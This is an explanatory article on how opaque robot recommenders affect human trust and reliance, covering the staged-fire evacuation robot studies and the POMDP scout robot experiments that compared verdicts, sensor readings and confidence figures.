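# Black-box recommenders in human-robot teams: opaque advice, trust calibration and its remedies

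## Robots that advise without showing their reasons

In a human-robot team, people and robots share a task, and the robot's part is often to advise. For example, a scout robot scans a building and reports that it is safe to enter, or a guide robot points down a corridor. A person then decides whether to act on the advice. The *recommender* is the robot or software agent that advises, and the *operator* is the person who decides. *Opacity* is the operator's inability to find out, in the time available, why the recommender advises an action, and it makes the recommender a black box to that operator. The operator can then easily act on wrong advice or reject right advice. Researchers have tried to reduce both mistakes by making the recommender reveal information such as its confidence or its sensor readings, with mixed results.

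### The evacuation robot

Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, studied the problem with a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The team recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and did not tell them what the research was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article there. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It led some volunteers straight to the room. For others it first entered the wrong room and circled twice, and for several it stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

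While the volunteer sat behind the closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through, which was marked with exit signs, was in a different direction.

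All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly minutes before. The remaining volunteers took part in small follow-up studies of other failures. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture across the entrance. Gizmodo reported that two of the six people in that study squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 left by the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), by team members Wagner, Robinette and Howard, reports that 27 of the 29 volunteers who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not, which is one more person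 than in Robinette's earlier totals.

The experiment shows that participants over-relied on unexplained advice, but not that the missing explanation caused the over-reliance. The robot pointed every participant to the back exit without giving a reason, so there was no comparison group to show what an explanation would have changed. A person was also controlling the robot, so it had no reasoning of its own to explain.

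Other causes are at least as plausible. The researchers suggested at the time that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. They also worried, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail. Most participants had noticed the earlier mistake. Some attributed the danger to the experiment, and many did not notice the exit sign at all. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), describes people in emergencies as tense and pliable, reacting to a robot without weighing how well it performs. The behaviour itself seems well established. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a study of 112 people that also used an unannounced smoke alarm, about 95% followed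 a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. The cause is less certain, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, still lists people's prior attitudes to automation and the robot's human likeness among the unresolved influences.

The nearest thing to the missing comparison is a computer simulation. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had online participants follow a simulated robot to a meeting room by a needlessly roundabout route. Then an emergency began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other. The robot's message varied between groups of about 60:

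| Message from the robot | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None (a group from an earlier study) | 12% |
| A bare request to follow | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages did significantly better than silence. The empty reason, "because I am a robot", did not, so there is only slight support here for the common worry that people will accept any reason that follows "because". The two exits were equally far away, so even the most effective message gave people no good reason to leave the crowd.

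In the simulation, people followed the robot more often when it gave reasons. This is only weak evidence that a lack of reasons wasn't what kept people following the physical robot in the hallway in 2016, because without an explanation, about one in eight people followed the simulated robot and nearly everyone followed the physical one. In earlier simulated mazes, too, a single failure halved the number of people who chose the robot's guidance.

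### The right to refuse

Advice differs from automation that simply acts because the operator has the right to refuse it. Wagner and colleagues include this right in their game-theoretic definition of a situation that calls for trust. Let M be the value to the operator of following advice that turns out well, V the value of following advice that turns out badly, and N the value of refusing. The situation calls for trust only if M > N > V, N stays roughly the same whatever the recommender does, and the operator believes that a good outcome is likely enough.

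Wagner and colleagues leave open how likely is enough. For an operator who cares only about the expected outcome, the figure follows from the three values. If p is the probability that the advice is right, following pays when

pM + (1 − p)V > N, that is, when p > (N − V) / (M − V).

Suppose following good advice is worth 10 to the operator, refusing advice is worth 6 and following bad advice is worth 0. Then the operator should follow the advice whenever p, the probability that it is good, is above 0.6. The threshold approaches 1 when refusing loses little and following bad advice would be disastrous.

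The formula assumes that the operator knows refusal is possible. A participant who never saw the exit sign had no N to compare, so Wagner and colleagues doubt whether the smoky hallway met their own conditions for trust. An operator can likewise have a formal right to refuse without knowing of any alternative.

### Where opacity comes from

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual starting definition of opacity in 2009, when writing about computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. As *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) recounts, Durán and Formanek later narrowed this to justification, so that a process is opaque if the person cannot access and survey all the steps that justify the result. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that Humphreys's wording makes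 opacity relative to a person, so the same machine can be opaque to one person but not to another.

That matters in practice because opacity has several sources, and a cure for one may do nothing for the rest.

Some models are too complex for anyone to follow. In machine learning, developers choose the general design and the training method, and training then sets the parameters. Zednik points out that these parameters interact in such complex ways that a developer who can read every value may still be unable to predict what the system will do with a given input. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) places large language models and all other systems built on neural networks in this class, and treats their unpredictability as both an operational and an ethical risk.

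In other cases, someone has the information and withholds it. In the staged fire, the researchers hid from the volunteers that a human was steering the robot. A manufacturer that keeps its software secret puts operators in much the same position.

An operator may also have the information but lack the training to use it. Most evacuees would learn very little from a printout of probabilities that an engineer would find informative. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's survey of the research, similarly criticizes explanations that give the system's whole chain of reasoning, because at best they tell people more than they want to know and at worst they rely on a kind of reasoning the recipient does not understand.

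An interface can also create opacity on its own, by showing only the verdict. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, built a simulated scout robot whose decisions come from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the robot has only imperfect observations of the world. An engineer can read everything in such a model, including how often the camera misses a gunman, the probability it assigns to a threat in a building, and how it weighs a teammate's safety against lost time. In one version of the robot, the operator got only its conclusion that a building was safe or dangerous. That version was a black box to its operator because the interface left out the reasons, not because the model was complex.

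The National Academies committee judged that people under heavy workload generally cannot take in extensive explanations, so these belong before the decision or in a review afterwards. During the action, operators depend mostly on what a display shows them at that moment. In a simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, a long explanation of the emergency persuaded no more people than one short sentence did, and it added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation.

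How much openness is enough depends on the person's job. Zednik's example is a bank's system for rating loan risk. The teller who types in an applicant's details needs to know what the fields and the risk score mean, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know what happens in between. The operator of a recommender, by contrast, could do without the parameters, and perhaps without most of the reasoning, if there were some way to tell whether the current advice is bad.

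### Trust, compliance and calibration

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is an action. Beliefs about a machine inform the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a system without relying on it, for example because they have no time to switch it on or feel surer of their own skill.

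With a recommender, the action to measure is *compliance*, the share of recommendations that the operator follows. Wang and colleagues used it as their behavioural measure of trust. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) describes their measure as the number of decisions in which the participant and the robot agree. This number is easy to record but slightly ambiguous, because it includes cases where the operator ignores the robot and reaches the same conclusion alone.

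People can also follow a robot for reasons other than trust. In one of the maze simulations that Wagner and colleagues describe, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus for getting out quickly. After a robot had guided them badly, they reported trusting it less, yet many kept using it because they thought poor guidance was better than none. In the staged fire, many participants probably inferred their trust from their own behaviour. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant that they had.

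*Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Much of the literature uses the older terms *misuse* and *disuse*, which Lee and See took from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately after unknowingly violating the assumptions on which it works, and disuse is rejecting what automation can do. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill workers who refused to use automated controllers.

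Raising or lowering trust across the board cures neither mistake. The aim is *calibration*, a match between the operator's trust and what the recommender can do. Lee and See call trust above the machine's real capability overtrust, and trust below it distrust. But trust can match capability overall and still be misplaced on individual recommendations. Imagine a robot that says either "safe" or "dangerous" and is right 80 times in 100, and two operators who each follow 80 of its 100 recommendations. One rejects exactly the 20 wrong ones. The other rejects 20 at random, which on average means 16 correct recommendations and only 4 wrong ones. The bottom row of the table adds an operator who never rejects a recommendation.

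| Operator | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the wrong advice | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Follows everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The first two operators have the same compliance rate, which matches the robot's success rate, so compliance alone cannot distinguish them. But the operator who rejects advice at random makes fewer correct decisions than the one who accepts everything. If accepting bad advice is as harmful as rejecting good advice, an operator who knows only that the robot is right 80% of the time does best to follow it every time. To do better, the operator needs a sign that varies with each recommendation, such as lower stated confidence when the robot is about to be wrong.

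Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity* for how closely it attaches to a particular function of the machine. Sanneman and Shah distinguish global from local calibration. In their example, a vehicle has learned mostly from motorway driving, and a passenger with an accurate idea of its overall record may still trust it too much in city streets. Calibrating trust for each recommendation is the most local form, and it is harder because bad advice may come even on an ordinary stretch of motorway.

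### The argument for transparency

*Transparency* is what a system or its interface reveals about its observations, reasoning, goals and limits. The case for it is a chain of three claims:

1. Information about the recommender improves the operator's understanding of it.
2. Better understanding brings the operator's trust closer to what the recommender can do.
3. Better-calibrated trust leads the operator to follow more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong.

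Wang and colleagues begin their paper by noting that researchers had theorised the middle claim, that people trust a robot more accurately if they understand more accurately how it decides. The chain as a whole also has support. The National Academies committee cites a review of 15 studies of transparent automation that found significant benefits. In one experiment the committee describes, displaying more of an agent's reasoning increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. So the whole chain can hold, but any step in it can also fail.

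An operator may not understand the information a robot gives because they have no time for it or cannot read it. Even an attentive operator will learn something false about the robot if the stated reason played no part in producing the recommendation. Operators can also feel well informed when they are not, so it matters whether researchers ask people how well they understand a robot or test them with questions that have right answers.

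Understanding may also have little effect on trust. Lee and See hold that people come to trust partly by analysis, partly by analogy with things they know and partly by feeling. The National Academies committee gives the example of a system that talks like a pilot and is trusted like one, whatever it says. An explanation can therefore raise trust through analogy or feeling without adding to understanding. The message "because I am an emergency robot" gave no information about either exit, yet it drew significantly more people than saying nothing did.

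Even a well-calibrated operator can decide badly. Someone who rightly distrusts a piece of advice may not have time to work out an alternative, or may not see one, like the evacuees who missed the exit sign. In the example of the two operators, rejecting wrong advice always led to the right action because there were only two options. With ten routes to choose from, an operator who correctly rejects the robot's route may well pick another bad one.

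A researcher who records only compliance cannot tell whether a problem lies in people's understanding of the advice, their trust in the robot or their behaviour. Sanneman and Shah recommend pairing a trust questionnaire with a behavioural measure, which separates trust from behaviour. An experiment also needs a test of understanding and separate counts of compliance with right and wrong advice.

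## A scout robot that reports its confidence or its sensor readings

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory used their simulated scout robot to compare ways of explaining advice. Some operators learned only whether the robot judged a building safe or dangerous. Others also received its sensor readings or a figure for its confidence. When the robot had a faulty camera, operators who received its confidence or the readings from all three sensors completed almost twice as many missions as those who received only its judgment. Readings from only two sensors did not help.

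### The reconnaissance task

In each mission, the operator and the robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first with a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a microphone that picks up conversations. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the operator decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

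Both possible mistakes waste time. An operator who enters a dangerous building without the gear dies, and the team has to search the whole town again. But the gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, so wearing it everywhere adds about eight minutes to a mission that has a time limit.

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* that they made the robot opaque on purpose. They chose not to colour each building red or green on the map or show operators the raw sensor readings, because they wanted to leave the robot something to explain and because raw readings might overload people. They made its errors deadly because earlier research had found that people will obey even an incompetent robot when little is at stake.

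Operators found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered a building, so they could learn which of its messages came before a mistake. This is much harder when feedback is late or missing.

### The robot's model and its six explanations

The robot chooses its advice with a POMDP. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) divides the model into six parts and gives the robot a sentence template for each. The robot fills in a template with values from its model.

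| Part of the model | What it contains in this task | Example of a sentence it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | The facts, some of them hidden: whether a building holds gunmen or chemicals, the operator's health, the time used | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Actions (A) | Moving to a location, and declaring it safe or dangerous | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
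| Transitions (P) | How likely each action is to lead to each new state, such as an injured operator | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" if you enter without gear |
| Observations (Ω) | The readings that the sensors can give | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation model (O) | How often each sensor gives each reading when a threat is present or absent | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
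| Rewards (R) | The value of searching every building and keeping the operator healthy, minus a cost for time | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The robot cannot observe the hidden facts directly, so it keeps a *belief*, which in a POMDP means a probability for each possible state. It updates this belief with each new sensor reading, according to the observation model. The robot then simulates the outcomes of declaring the building safe and of declaring it dangerous, weights them by its belief, and chooses the declaration with the higher expected reward. The researchers wrote the model by hand but later built a version of the robot that learns.

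The robot's verdict therefore depends on its priorities as well as its evidence. Suppose that wearing the gear adds one minute to the search and a death adds ten minutes of repeated searching. If only time matters, the gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above one in ten. A robot with those rewards would call a building dangerous even when it was 80% likely to be safe. Another robot that had the same readings but gave less weight to the operator's life might call it safe. An operator who receives only the verdict cannot tell whether a warning reflects strong evidence of danger or a cautious robot.

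Such sentences are *faithful explanations*, meaning that they describe what actually produced the recommendation, but each reveals only one part of the process. The confidence figure, for example, is the probability in the robot's belief. Wang and colleagues note that probability and confidence are generally different concepts, and that they used probability to approximate confidence.

The operator also cannot ask about an alternative, a limitation of this type of explanation that Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) point out in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*. Their method lets the user of a search robot draw a different route, then compares what the two routes would achieve on average. In one example, the user's route would have scored higher than the robot's, 334 against 270, given where the target turned out to be. But the target's location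 was unknown in advance, and across all the places it could have been, the robot's plan found it more than twice as often. The scout robot could give such an explanation when it advises gear for a building that turns out to be empty. Kraske and colleagues worked through two examples but did not test the method on users.

### From sensor readings to a confidence figure

An example with invented numbers shows how the robot turns readings into confidence. Suppose that 30% of buildings contain gunmen, and that gunmen are the only danger. The camera misses them 30% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe buildings. The microphone picks up a hostile conversation in 80% of buildings with gunmen and, by mistake, in 10% of safe ones. Assume also that the two sensors' errors are independent of each other, both in buildings with gunmen and in safe ones.

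The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(danger | reading) = P(reading | danger) × P(danger) / [P(reading | danger) × P(danger) + P(reading | safe) × P(safe)]

If the camera image shows no gunmen, the probability of danger falls from 0.30 to

(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.755 ≈ 0.12.

If the microphone then picks up a hostile conversation, each term is multiplied by the chance of hearing one:

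(0.09 × 0.80) / (0.09 × 0.80 + 0.665 × 0.10) = 0.072 / 0.1385 ≈ 0.52.

The building is now slightly more likely to be dangerous than safe, because the microphone reading is stronger evidence than the camera image. A clear image is about three times as likely in a safe building as in a dangerous one, but a hostile conversation is eight times as likely in a dangerous building as in a safe one.

Now suppose that the camera is as bad as before, but the robot's observation model wrongly has it missing only 2% of gunmen. From the same two readings, the robot calculates

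(0.30 × 0.02 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.0665) = 0.0048 / 0.0713 ≈ 0.07.

It therefore tells the operator that it is 93% confident the building is safe. But only 48% of buildings that produce these readings are safe. The robot calculated its confidence correctly and reported it faithfully, but the figure is wrong because the sensor model behind it is inaccurate.

An experienced operator might still find the 93% figure useful. When the image is clear and the microphone picks up nothing hostile, the robot calculates a 99.8% chance that the building is safe. An operator who had seen many figures above 99% might take 93% as a warning, but one who took it at face value would go in without the gear.

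There is evidence that people take such figures at face value. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified cities from photographs with advice from an AI system. The system was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident system noticed the overconfidence. As a whole, that group followed wrong advice more often than the group with accurate confidence did, and the advice improved its accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the group with accurate confidence. People with the underconfident system rejected more good advice and gained 6.5 points.

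In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. Participants followed the overconfident system's wrong advice less often, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of the correct ones, so their results did not significantly improve.

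In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated ground robot past craters, either by driving it themselves or by letting it drive. Before a task, the robot simulated its own plan 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Teams that received these calculated reports failed significantly less often than teams that received none. Other participants received random reports instead. People tended to drive more themselves when the report was poor and less when it was good, whether or not it was accurate.

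### The experiments with the scout robot

The first results came from a pilot reported in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015). It analysed data from 121 of the people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person carried out three missions with the same robot, which either was always right or had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. The faulty robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe, but it never called a safe building dangerous. Half of the participants received only the robot's verdicts, while the other half also received the readings from its chemical sensor and camera and a remark about whether to wear the gear. People who received these explanations felt they understood the robot better, but they did not complete more missions.

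The researchers then added two new kinds of message. One gave the readings from all three sensors, including the microphone. The other gave the robot's confidence in its verdict, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." With the faulty robot, the averages for the four groups in Wang and colleagues' analysis were:

| Message added to the verdict | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Advice followed | Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
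|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Two sensor readings | 43.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Three sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Confidence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 | 5.51 |

The groups given three sensor readings or the robot's stated confidence did significantly better on missions and correct decisions than the groups given two sensor readings or no explanation. The two better groups did not differ significantly from each other, nor did the two worse ones.

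Wang and colleagues give the robot's error rate as 16.7%, so an operator who always obeyed it would make the correct decision 83.3% of the time. People without explanations did worse, at 71.9%. They knew from experience that the robot made mistakes but could not tell which verdicts were wrong, so they often rejected correct ones. People who saw the robot's confidence did almost nine percentage points better than an operator who always obeyed.

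The published averages do not show how often people followed right and wrong advice separately, but it is possible to estimate this. The operator has only two options, so a correct decision means either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If f is the share of advice followed, c the share of correct decisions and w the share of advice that was wrong, then operators followed wrong advice in (f − c + w) / 2 of all decisions. For the group without explanations this gives (0.742 − 0.719 + 0.167) / 2, or about 0.095, which is 57% of the wrong advice. The same calculation for all four groups gives:

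| Message added to the verdict | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensor readings | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

These figures are rough because they assume that the robot was wrong equally often in every group, and because teams that had to restart visited some buildings again. In these figures, though, operators who were given the robot's confidence or three sensor readings followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Total compliance reflects little of this improvement, because the first change raises it and the second lowers it. In Wang and colleagues' statistical tests, the explanations had no significant effect on compliance with the faulty robot.

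### Why two sensor readings did not help

The faulty camera never reported gunmen, even when they were present. When the robot called a building safe, its two-sensor message reported no chemicals and no gunmen, whether the building was safe or had gunmen waiting inside. An attentive operator could work out that the camera was broken but still not know whether to wear the gear this time. Wearing it for every building would have been the cautious solution, but the time limit discouraged that.

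Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to state the problem exactly. They measure the value of information by the improvement it allows in a decision:

Δ = R − R∅

R is the average result for a perfect reasoner who sees the information before each choice, and R∅ is the average result of the best choice without it. If a message is equally likely in safe and dangerous buildings, it cannot change the best choice, so R equals R∅ and the message has no value. An operator who had just heard "safe" was in this situation when the two readings arrived.

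The microphone changed this because its readings could conflict with the camera's. If the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the operator had a reason to put on the gear despite the robot's verdict. The confidence figure provided much the same warning, because when the robot was wrong, conflicting readings lowered its confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could learn a simple rule, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75%.

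Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has the prediction and all the information behind it. Scout operators did not have that information, so the messages could give them new information. But a perfect reasoner who received all three readings and knew the sensors' error rates would gain nothing more from the confidence figure. The figure saves a human operator the work of combining the readings, and the readings show which sensor disagrees with the others.

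*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI advice in general, takes the common view that explanations improve joint performance to the extent that they let people verify a recommendation. The microphone reading fits this view because it gave operators a partial check on the robot's verdict. But operators did at least as well with the confidence figure, which gave them nothing to check, so a warning can be enough if it comes at the right times.

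People may also value information that does not improve their judgement. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) covers robots controlled by foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. One participant called real-world data on a robot's performance "crucial", but only one kind of information in the study, an estimated success rate, significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. In the scout pilot, two sensor readings made people feel better informed but did not improve their results.

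With the robot that never erred, none of the explanations significantly affected missions, correct decisions, trust or self-rated understanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that these operators never had to question the robot and may not have read its explanations closely. The robot also gave no wrong advice, so an explanation could help only by stopping people from rejecting correct advice. People followed 87.8% of its advice when it stated its confidence and 93.4% when it explained nothing. The difference was not significant, but stating confidence could plausibly lead people to reject more correct advice, because any doubt this robot expressed was unwarranted.

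### How strong the evidence is

Wang and colleagues presented the 2016 results in two papers that share their data, so the papers count as one experiment, not an experiment and its replication. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, presented in New Zealand in March, had 140 people in its analysis. The paper on POMDP-generated explanations, presented in Singapore in May, had 202. The averages for the groups that appear in both papers are the same apart from rounding. With the faulty robot, for example, both papers report trust of 4.31 without an explanation, 6.07 with three sensor readings and 6.15 with stated confidence.

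The participant counts also suggest that the May paper reused the pilot. The pilot had 121 people, and the March paper lists 81 who received the robot's confidence or three sensor readings. These add up to 202, the same number as in the May paper.

The researchers designed the two successful messages only after they had analysed the pilot, so the people without explanations took part in an earlier round than the people they are compared with. Random assignment within each round does not rule out differences between the rounds. The robot may also have changed. Wang and colleagues report that the software used only the chemical sensor and the camera in the two-sensor condition. If the microphone was new in the second round, it may have affected the robot's verdicts as well as its messages.

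Another weakness is that the May paper excludes 18 people who skipped survey questions or left the simulation, all of them from groups that received explanations. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, warn that dropout often differs between the conditions of online experiments, which undermines random assignment. In one of their examples, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of the people asked to justify their views on gun control quit, and most of them opposed it. Nobody quit the group that had nothing to write. The writing task therefore seemed to increase support for gun control, but only because opponents had quit.

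Something similar could have happened with the scout robot if impatient or confused people gave up on the explanations, but dropout alone is unlikely to account for the difference in completed missions. Each of the new groups was planned to have 25 people, and the March paper lists 18 who received three sensor readings from the faulty robot and 19 who received its confidence. If all the missing people had stayed and failed every mission, the completion rates would have been about 67% with three sensor readings and 74% with confidence, still well above the 52% without an explanation.

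The March paper also contains some inconsistencies. Its group sizes add up to 142 people instead of 140. Its overall averages for self-rated understanding are 5.96 for confidence and 5.52 for three sensor readings, but these two figures seem to be swapped. It reports 5.51 for people who saw the faulty robot's confidence and 5.53 for people who saw the perfect robot's, so the overall average for confidence cannot be 5.96. The separate results for each robot agree with the May paper and are safer to use.

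The main result is still plausible, because the difference in completed missions is very large and there is a clear reason why three sensor readings should help where two did not. But the result comes from one simulated task, with a single faulty sensor, errors in only one direction and immediate feedback. A robot with a broken microphone as well as a broken camera might give no warning at all. Results from other settings are less encouraging. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

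### Trust in a robot with a broken camera

People who saw the faulty robot's confidence rated their trust in its ability at 6.15 out of 7, and those who saw the perfect robot's confidence rated theirs at 6.18. This looks like a failure of calibration, because the faulty robot was wrong about one time in six and the perfect one was never wrong. In the pilot, Wang and colleagues had written that explanations should not make the weaker robot seem more trustworthy.

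The researchers replied in 2016 that the explanations had made the faulty robot more useful. People who saw its confidence could often tell when it was wrong, while people who got no explanation had to guess. The results support this, since operators completed 97% of their missions with the faulty robot that stated its confidence and 95% with the perfect robot that did the same. If trust means expecting the robot to help with the mission, the two robots deserved almost equal trust.

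A later analysis supports this. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues examined what 105 people who worked with the faulty robot did immediately before and after one of its mistakes. Trust was highest among people who ignored the wrong recommendation and then followed the next correct one. It was significantly lower among people who followed both. By the third mission, trust correlated much more strongly with making correct decisions (0.54) than with following the robot (0.28). These operators seem to have trusted the robot most when they could tell its good advice from its bad advice. But the data come from the same experiment, and because people reported their trust after each mission, success may have made them rate the robot more generously.

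The reply works less well if trust in the robot's *ability* means trust in its sensors. Adding a confidence figure did not improve the camera. An operator who rated the robot 6 out of 7 might reasonably send it to photograph a building from a distance, where the microphone could not make up for the camera. The operator would then be relying on the robot's weakest part, and could not have learned from the confidence figure that the camera was the weakest.

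Even so, people who saw only the confidence figure rated their understanding of how the robot made its decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 among people who received no explanation. Wang and colleagues found this concerning, because the figure revealed none of the robot's inner workings. They also acknowledged that they had not tested how well people actually understood the robot.

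## Cadets who saw the robot's confidence: better decisions, weaker diagnosis

In *Is It My Looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues added a test of understanding to the scout robot task and recruited cadets at a US military academy. Cadets who saw the robot's confidence made better decisions and felt they understood the robot better, but they were worse at identifying which part of it was broken.

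### Eight missions with a faulty robot

Each cadet carried out eight missions, searching 15 buildings in each, with ten minutes to enter them all. The task was the same as before, but the timings were different. The protective gear took 20 seconds to put on and another 20 to take off. Cadets who met danger without it no longer had to restart the mission, but they were injured and the team lost three minutes.

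The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. The researchers varied whether it stated its confidence, whether it admitted its mistakes and promised to learn from them, and whether it looked like a dog or a machine on wheels. This gave eight versions (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). Every cadet worked with all eight, one per mission and in varying order, so the researchers could compare each cadet's results with and without the confidence figure. At the start of each mission, the researchers told the cadet that the robot was a new one.

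| Average per mission | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

All five differences are statistically significant. An operator who always obeyed this robot would make the correct decision 80% of the time. The cadets did worse than that when they had only the verdict, and about five percentage points better when they also saw the robot's confidence.

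Trust and compliance moved in opposite directions. When the robot gave no confidence figure, cadets followed 89.3% of its advice but rated their trust in it at only 2.99 out of 7. Wang and colleagues call this compliance over-trust, but the cadets over-relied on a robot they did not much trust, perhaps because they had little other information.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, later found a similar gap in the same data. A questionnaire on how readily the cadets trusted other people did not predict how often they followed the robot. Their response to its first recommendation was a weak predictor. Cadets who followed that recommendation complied about four percentage points more often afterwards.

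Each cadet worked with both kinds of robot, but comparison between them was not the main cause of the silent robot's low trust ratings. After the first mission, when each cadet had met only one robot, trust already averaged 5.00 for the robot that showed its confidence and 2.91 for the one that didn't.

The robot's other features mattered less. Cadets trusted the dog-like robot less than the wheeled one after the first mission (3.58 against 4.39), but the difference was no longer significant from the second mission on. Admitting mistakes had no significant effect of its own. The robot said it would update its algorithms back at base, but the cadets never worked with it again, so they could not see whether it improved.

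The number of cadets is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report 61, which fits their statistical tests, but the 14 women and 39 men they count add up to 53. Gurney and colleagues also give 53, and warn that their counts may differ from the original ones because some people did not complete the questionnaire. Eight cadets may therefore have carried out the missions without answering every survey. This is unlikely to change the effects on trust and correct decisions much, because they are so large.

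### When the gear is worth wearing

The time costs make it possible to work out how a cadet should use a confidence figure. Suppose that only time counts, and let p be the probability that the building is dangerous. Going in without gear then loses 180p seconds on average, while the gear always costs 40 seconds. Wearing it pays when

180p > 40, that is, when p > 40/180 ≈ 0.22.

If the robot says "safe" with 78% confidence, the chance of danger is 22%, and going in unprotected loses about as much time on average as wearing the gear. At 67% confidence, the chance of danger is 33%, and going in unprotected loses 59 seconds on average. The cadet should then wear the gear, even though the robot is twice as likely to be right as wrong.

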